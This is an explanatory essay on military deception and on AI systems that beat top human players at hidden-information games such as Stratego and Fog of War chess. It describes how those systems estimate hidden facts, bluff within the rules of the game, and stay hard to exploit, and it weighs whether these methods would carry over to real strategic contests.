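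Ryan and Singer describe how US military doctrine requires central control of a deception so that every unit involved presents the same story. A fake tank battalion needs more than tank-shaped objects, because real tanks also leave tracks, burn fuel, send radio messages and have crews who phone home. If each independent check has a 10 per cent chance of exposing a decoy, the decoy has a 59 per cent chance of surviving five checks and a 4 per cent chance of surviving thirty. Making the decoy more convincing also makes it more expensive, and at some point building a real tank may be cheaper.

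This favours a superintelligent observer, which could compare far more records than any human staff and notice small contradictions between them. But consulting more people does not always help. *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating and Applications to Communication Games* (Kartik, Lee and Suen, 2019) considers several interested parties who inform the same listener. Under some conditions, if the parties incur a loss by concealing or falsifying information, each reveals more when the others do. If they incur a loss by proving the truth instead, each may leave it to the others, and an additional informant can make the listener worse off.

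AI can also make it easier to keep a lie consistent. Geist and Blumenthal point out that armies have usually planned deception haphazardly, and quote a description of British planners in the Second World War as working like students preparing a hoax. An AI system could write a year of messages for an imaginary battalion, with matching fuel orders, sick lists and complaints about the food. It would have more trouble faking physical evidence, such as the tracks of 40 tanks in a field.

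A deceiver can reduce the cost further by making real objects look fake. If 10 real launchers stand among 90 crude decoys, a good sensor will soon pick them out. The deceiver could spend heavily to improve all 90 decoys, but it is cheaper to fix plywood panels to the 10 launchers so that they look like decoys too. Either way, the observer sees 100 similar objects. The panels fail if the observer can measure something they don't change, such as the depth of the ruts a heavy launcher leaves.

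Many lies also only need to last until the opponent acts. Before a Ukrainian attack near the village of Lyptsi in December 2024, drones dropped loudspeakers playing recorded Ukrainian voices behind Russian lines. Ryan and Singer report that Ukrainian robots then attacked somewhere the Russians did not expect and took the trench. A thermal camera could have shown that nobody was standing near the loudspeakers, but only if someone had pointed it there in time.

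Comparing evidence quickly usually means collecting it in one place, which gives the deceiver another target. If thirty sensors feed one computer, an intruder who controls that computer can falsify all their readings consistently without building any decoys. An observer can guard against this by keeping some instruments separate and sending people to look, but this makes the comparison slower.

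## What do machines that win games of hidden information show?

In many board and card games, opponents hide their forces, probe and bluff, much as they do in war. Unlike in war, both sides can usually check afterwards exactly what was hidden. Games are therefore a good way to measure how much a player gains from better reasoning against an opponent with secrets. In late 2016 and early 2017, two AI systems, DeepStack and Libratus, beat professionals at two-player no-limit Texas hold'em poker. In this game, an opponent holds one of only 1,326 possible hands, so a program can consider them all.

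Since then, AI systems have beaten the best human players at games with far more hidden information. Two of these systems, Ataraxos and Obscuro, handle that information in different ways.

### Ataraxos and 10³³ arrangements

In Stratego, each player secretly arranges 40 pieces: soldiers of ten kinds, some bombs and a flag. The players then take turns moving one piece. When a piece attacks another, both players see what the two pieces are, and the weaker one usually leaves the board. Capturing the flag wins the game. The opponent's pieces can be arranged in more than 10³³ ways, so a player lacks up to 110 bits of information at the start, compared with about 10 for a poker hand. Listing every arrangement at a billion a second would take a computer about 30 million billion years.

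*Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, 2025) describes how Ataraxos works with a sample of likely arrangements instead. The first component of Ataraxos is a pair of neural networks, one to arrange the pieces and one to move them. The networks learned only by playing against themselves, and training made them more likely to repeat choices that had led to wins.

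Hidden information makes this kind of learning unstable. In rock-paper-scissors, a learner that always shifted towards whatever beat its last version would go from rock to paper to scissors and back without improving. The researchers damped such cycles by pulling the networks towards random play. They started with a strong pull and large learning steps, then reduced both. When they reduced the pull too quickly, the networks improved fast but then stopped learning, and their play often became predictable enough to exploit.

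The second component is a belief network, which predicts the identities of the opponent's hidden pieces one at a time. The researchers trained it on Ataraxos's own games, where those identities were recorded at every move. Its inputs include how each piece has behaved. For example, a piece that fled from a known captain is probably weaker than a captain, unless the opponent is bluffing. The networks also receive a record of how Ataraxos's own pieces have behaved, which helps them account for what the opponent may have inferred.

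The third component is a search before each move, which takes little more than a second. Ataraxos draws possible arrangements from the belief network, plays out each candidate move up to 40 moves ahead, and averages the predicted results. Suppose an unknown piece is weaker than the attacker in 70 per cent of the sampled arrangements. If attacking a weaker piece gives a 60 per cent chance of winning the game and attacking a stronger one gives 30 per cent, the attack gives a 0.7 × 60 + 0.3 × 30 = 51 per cent chance overall. Ataraxos compares this with the other moves, makes the better ones somewhat more probable, and picks a move at random with those probabilities.

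Ataraxos played 20 games over three weeks against Pim Niemeijer, the most decorated Stratego player in history, and won 15, lost 1 and drew 4. Niemeijer knew that it would not adapt to him, so he could search for a weakness and exploit it repeatedly. At the 2025 world championship, Ataraxos won 38 of 40 games against attendees. Its training took 163 million games and cost less than $8,000. DeepNash, which DeepMind announced in 2022, needed 5.5 billion games, and Sokota and colleagues estimate that its training cost at least $3 million. DeepNash still lost to most of the highest-ranked players it met at the 2023 championship.

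The researchers also used Elo ratings to measure how much the belief network helps. On this scale, a 100-point lead means an expected score of 64 per cent. The move network alone rated 2095. Adding a search that assumed the opponent had played at random raised the rating to 2148, and replacing that assumption with the trained belief network raised it to 2218. The belief network therefore added about 70 points, although the margins of error overlap slightly.

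The search assumes that both sides will continue to play as the move network would, and a penalty normally keeps its choices close to that network's. When the researchers removed the penalty, the rating fell to 1733, far below that of the network without search, because the search had found plans that worked only against the assumed opponent.

### Obscuro and the fog of war

Fog of War chess is ordinary chess except that players see only their own pieces and the squares those pieces can move to. Nobody announces check, and a player wins by capturing the king. Both sides start from the usual position, so all the hidden information comes from moves made out of sight.

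Zhang and Sandholm (2026), in *General search techniques without common knowledge for imperfect-information games*, present Obscuro, which does most of its work during the game. On each turn it goes through five steps:

1. Track: it lists every position consistent with what it has seen. There are 17,264 on average, and usually no more than a million.
2. Sample: it picks a few hundred of these positions at random, because it has no time to analyse them all.
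3. Solve: it calculates an approximately balanced strategy for both sides, from which neither would gain by departing.
4. Extend: it looks further ahead along the lines that matter to that strategy, judges the new positions with the ordinary chess program Stockfish, and solves again until its time runs out.
5. Choose: it plays a move from the resulting strategy, sometimes at random.

The third step must account for what the opponent knows, what the opponent thinks Obscuro knows, and so on. Zhang and Sandholm give an example in which nine such levels of reasoning connect two positions, each reached after only two moves by each side. Following every chain would be infeasible, so Obscuro drops a position once it knows that the opponent knows that Obscuro has ruled that position out. This shortcut could in theory discard something important, but it works well in practice.

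Obscuro also limits its randomness. It never chooses among more than three moves, and it plays the most probable one when its calculation suggests that choosing at random would be unsafe. It scored 70 per cent against a version without these limits. The calculated probabilities are only approximate, so a version that followed them exactly would sometimes play moves whose probability should be zero.

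Obscuro, running on an ordinary desktop computer, beat the world's top-ranked player 16–4. It won 97 of 100 games against people of varying strength and scored 85 per cent against the best earlier program.

### Winning without seeing

Neither system can see the hidden pieces. In a typical Fog of War position, thousands of possibilities remain when Obscuro moves. These systems win partly by estimating the hidden facts well and partly by handling the remaining uncertainty better than people do.

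In a third game, Generals.io, a program learned to form such estimates without anyone designing it to. Two armies spread across a foggy map and each tries to capture the other's base. Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026), in *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent with no separate belief network and found that one part of its neural network concentrates on the area where the opponent's base probably is. After the armies had met but before the base was in view, this part picked the right block of squares or one next to it on 79 per cent of turns, compared with 12 per cent for guessing. It picked exactly the right block on only 32 per cent of turns. In one game it narrowed the area further when no attack came, perhaps because an opponent based nearby would have arrived by then. Straka and colleagues have not shown that the agent's moves depend on this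 part of the network.

Such estimates also rest on assumptions about the opponent. Ataraxos's belief network was trained on games in which both sides played like Ataraxos. To make it work better against people, the researchers randomly switched off parts of the network during training, a standard way to keep a model from relying on narrow patterns. Obscuro samples the possible positions evenly, then weights them partly by how likely they are under the strategy it has calculated. Either system's estimates could be badly wrong against an opponent who plays unusually.

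Gathering information helps players in both Stratego and Fog of War chess, but it has drawbacks. Attacking in Stratego reveals the opponent's piece, but also shows the opponent the attacking piece. Ataraxos keeps its scouts, weak pieces that can attack from across the board, for longer than human players do. Physics Today's *AI researchers solve game theory behind Stratego* notes that a player with fewer pieces can often gain an advantage by knowing more than the opponent. In Fog of War chess, the number of possible positions can rise from hundreds to millions and fall back within a few moves. It could exceed a billion but almost never does, because both players keep trying to see more.

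The systems also hide information well. Players who studied Ataraxos found its pieces unusually hard to identify from how they moved, and its starting arrangements less predictable than people's. It surrounds its flag with bombs in only about two-thirds of games, so an opponent can't count on finding the flag behind them.

Both systems bluff, although nobody programmed them to. In one game, Obscuro's bishop captured on a square that it knew the enemy queen defended. Obscuro's own queen did not protect the bishop, but the opponent could not see that. By the usual reckoning, a queen is worth nine pawns and a bishop three. Taking the bishop with the queen would gain three if the bishop was unprotected and lose six overall if it was protected, so it is worth doing only if more than two-thirds of such captures are bluffs. Zewe (2026), in *This game-playing AI is the new champ at Stratego*, quotes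 a remark that each bluff is worth less the more a player bluffs, because the opponent comes to expect it. Ataraxos uses some bluffs less often than people do, and uses others that people consider far too risky.

When the systems can't get any more information, they still have to choose which risks to take. In a losing position against the top-ranked player, Obscuro sent its queen a long way around the board to attack the enemy king, leaving its own king undefended. Obscuro won because the opponent didn't see the attack coming. If he had, he could easily have stopped it, or won with a counterattack.

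Much of this skill does not require explicitly guessing each hidden piece. In Barrage Stratego, a faster version with eight pieces a side, Ataraxos's move network beat Niemeijer 26–21 with 3 draws, without the belief network or the search. With both, Ataraxos beat him 31–14 with 5 draws, even though he had already had 50 games to study its habits.

### Why the best players still lose

The best programs at ordinary chess almost never lose to people, but these systems lose quite often.

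| System and game | Opponent | Wins | Losses | Draws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ataraxos, Stratego | Niemeijer | 15 | 1 | 4 |
| Ataraxos, Barrage Stratego | Niemeijer | 31 | 14 | 5 |
| Obscuro, Fog of War chess | Top-ranked player | 16 | 4 | 0 |
| Generals.io agent | Mithraaaa, one of the two strongest players | 189 | 67 | 0 |
| Generals.io agent | shimatetsu, the other | 32 | 18 | 0 |

Good play makes some of these defeats unavoidable. After one common opening in Fog of War chess, White can threaten either Black's king or a pawn, and Black has no reply that protects both. If Black always guarded the king, White could take the pawn every time, so Black must leave the king exposed now and then, and will sometimes lose it on the next move. Obscuro takes this gamble with a small probability, so a beginner who happened to attack the king at the right moment would beat it in three moves. When Obscuro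 played 10,000 games against itself, ten ended within six moves a side.

If Obscuro never took such chances, an opponent who worked out its strategy could predict its moves and would in effect see the whole board, while Obscuro still could not. This is why the best strategy is usually a mixed one, as in hide-and-seek. A perfect rock-paper-scissors player picks each throw at random a third of the time, and so loses about a third of all games even to a child who always throws rock. Those losses do not mean that a cleverer player could do better against a perfect opponent.

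A better measure is exploitability, which is how far a strategy's result falls below the balanced result when the opponent plays the best counter to it. Kubicek, Lisý and Sandholm (2026), in *Test-time Reinforcement Learning in Imperfect Information Games*, illustrate the problem with a coin game. Two players secretly choose heads or tails. The first wins 1 if both choose heads, 2 if both choose tails, and otherwise nothing. If both play the balanced strategy, choosing heads two-thirds of the time, the first player wins an average of 2/3.

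Suppose the first player believes that the opponent chooses heads 70 per cent of the time. The best reply is always heads, for an average of 0.7. But an opponent who notices can switch to tails and leave the first player with nothing, so the strategy's exploitability is the full 2/3. Tossing a fair coin would have an exploitability of only 1/6, because no opponent could reduce the average below 1/2.

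Obscuro, by contrast, doesn't adapt its play to its opponent, so it misses some easy wins against weak players, but its habits are harder to exploit. An agent that did adapt could win more often, but it would risk the same failure as the king-hiding programs in InfoChess.

A winning record doesn't show how exploitable a system is. KataGo, for example, lost games to a much weaker Go program. Researchers can calculate exploitability exactly only for small games, and Stratego is far too large. Niemeijer's 20 games were a fair test, but a hostile program could play millions. The records are also imprecise, since a score of 16–4 is consistent with a true winning rate anywhere between about 56 and 94 per cent.

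### What longer thinking adds

Zhang and Sandholm also tested how much Obscuro gains from more time. With an eighth of a second per move, it scored 56.4 per cent against a copy with a sixteenth. They kept doubling the time, playing 10,000 games at each step. The score for the version with more time stayed near 56 per cent for the first three doublings and then fell, reaching 52.3 per cent for 16 seconds against 8. The first three doublings added about 137 Elo points in total, and the last three added about 49.

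The eight doublings together increased thinking time 256-fold and added about 240 points, which means the version with the most time would be expected to score 80 per cent against the version with the least. Better judgement of positions helped about as much as the extra time. The full Obscuro, which uses Stockfish's judgement, scored 82 per cent against a version that used a crude count of pieces and visible squares instead. A superintelligence would presumably both judge positions better and do more thinking.

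The shrinking gains do not show that Obscuro is close to the best possible play. Ordinary chess programs also gain less from each doubling, although nothing is hidden from them. Better methods may raise the limit. Ataraxos's search adjusts its strategy only once before each move, which restricts how much it can improve. Kubicek and colleagues instead let a program keep training during the game, and it won more than 80 per cent of its Battleship games against an opponent that did not keep training.

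### From the board to a real contest

The developers of these systems expect them to be useful beyond games. Zewe reports that Ataraxos could be adapted to help people with military manoeuvres, business negotiations and cybersecurity. Gabriele Farina, the senior researcher on the project, says that real problems often involve too many possibilities to enumerate, and that a general method for handling this is a major advance. Google DeepMind (2022) made a similar claim for DeepNash. Sokota and colleagues say, more specifically, that practical AI is now within reach for many strategic problems for which people can build "fast, accurate simulators".

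Ataraxos shows that the number of possibilities is less of an obstacle than it was. But all 10³³ arrangements use the same twelve types of piece, which both sides know, and the belief network can't represent a thirteenth. If a general's enemy has a secret radar mode or a new kind of decoy, the general's list of possibilities may not include it, in which case no method of sampling from the list will find it.

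A simulator is even harder to replace. Straka and colleagues checked theirs by replaying 10,000 recorded games of Generals.io, and it matched the real game on every square at every turn. It can simulate more than 40 million turns a second, or over seven months of play at the game's normal pace. Nobody could check a simulated war this way, because there are few wars to compare it with and no two follow the same rules.

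Even a small error in a simulator can make a search perform much worse. Ataraxos's rating fell to 1733 although its search used the exact rules of Stratego and was wrong only about how opponents would play. A simulated crisis would be wrong about both the opponent and the rules. The search would favor plans that exploit those errors, and these would look excellent in the simulation but fail in a real crisis.

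*Look-ahead Reasoning with a Learned Model in Imperfect Information Games* (2025) describes a program that learns its own simplified model of a game and plans with it, a first step towards removing the need for explicit rules. The program still needs experience of the game to learn the model. So far the method covers only two-player games without chance events, and the evidence that it makes play less exploitable comes from small games.

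That experience is scarce in real contests. At half an hour a game, a person would take about 9,300 years to play 163 million games of Stratego without a break. Each game also gave the belief network the true answer to every guess, whereas intelligence agencies may wait decades for the truth or never learn it. Ataraxos needed about a thirtieth as many games as DeepNash. Four more improvements of that size would reduce the number to about 200, which is still far more than the number of wars between any two countries. A superintelligence might need much less practice, as people do, because it could draw on knowledge from elsewhere. But Ataraxos and Obscuro learned or calculated their play for one kind of game at a time, so their results provide little evidence that a superintelligence could do this.

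Games also fix what each side wants. Sokota and colleagues set new AI records in Hanabi, a card game in which all the players cooperate, and dou dizhu, in which two players team up against a third. In both games, every pair of players is either entirely on the same side or entirely opposed. Real rivals usually share some interests as well, and neither can be sure how much the other would give up to protect them. A balanced strategy can't guarantee such rivals a result, because that guarantee holds only when one side's gain is exactly the other's loss.

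Some real problems come much closer to a game. In cybersecurity, engineers can copy a company's software and run an attacking program against a defending program on the copy millions of times. The copy would include flaws that nobody had discovered, which a simulator written from a description would leave out. But this method would not account for employees, who might give a password to a stranger over the phone.

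A fairly cheap experiment could show how well these methods work in unexpected situations. Researchers could give Ataraxos's opponent a piece that moves in a way Ataraxos never encountered in training, withhold the new rule from Ataraxos, and measure how much of its advantage remains. They could also train a program solely to beat it. Similar tests could be run on a negotiating or military version, comparing its choices with those that human experts had recorded in advance.
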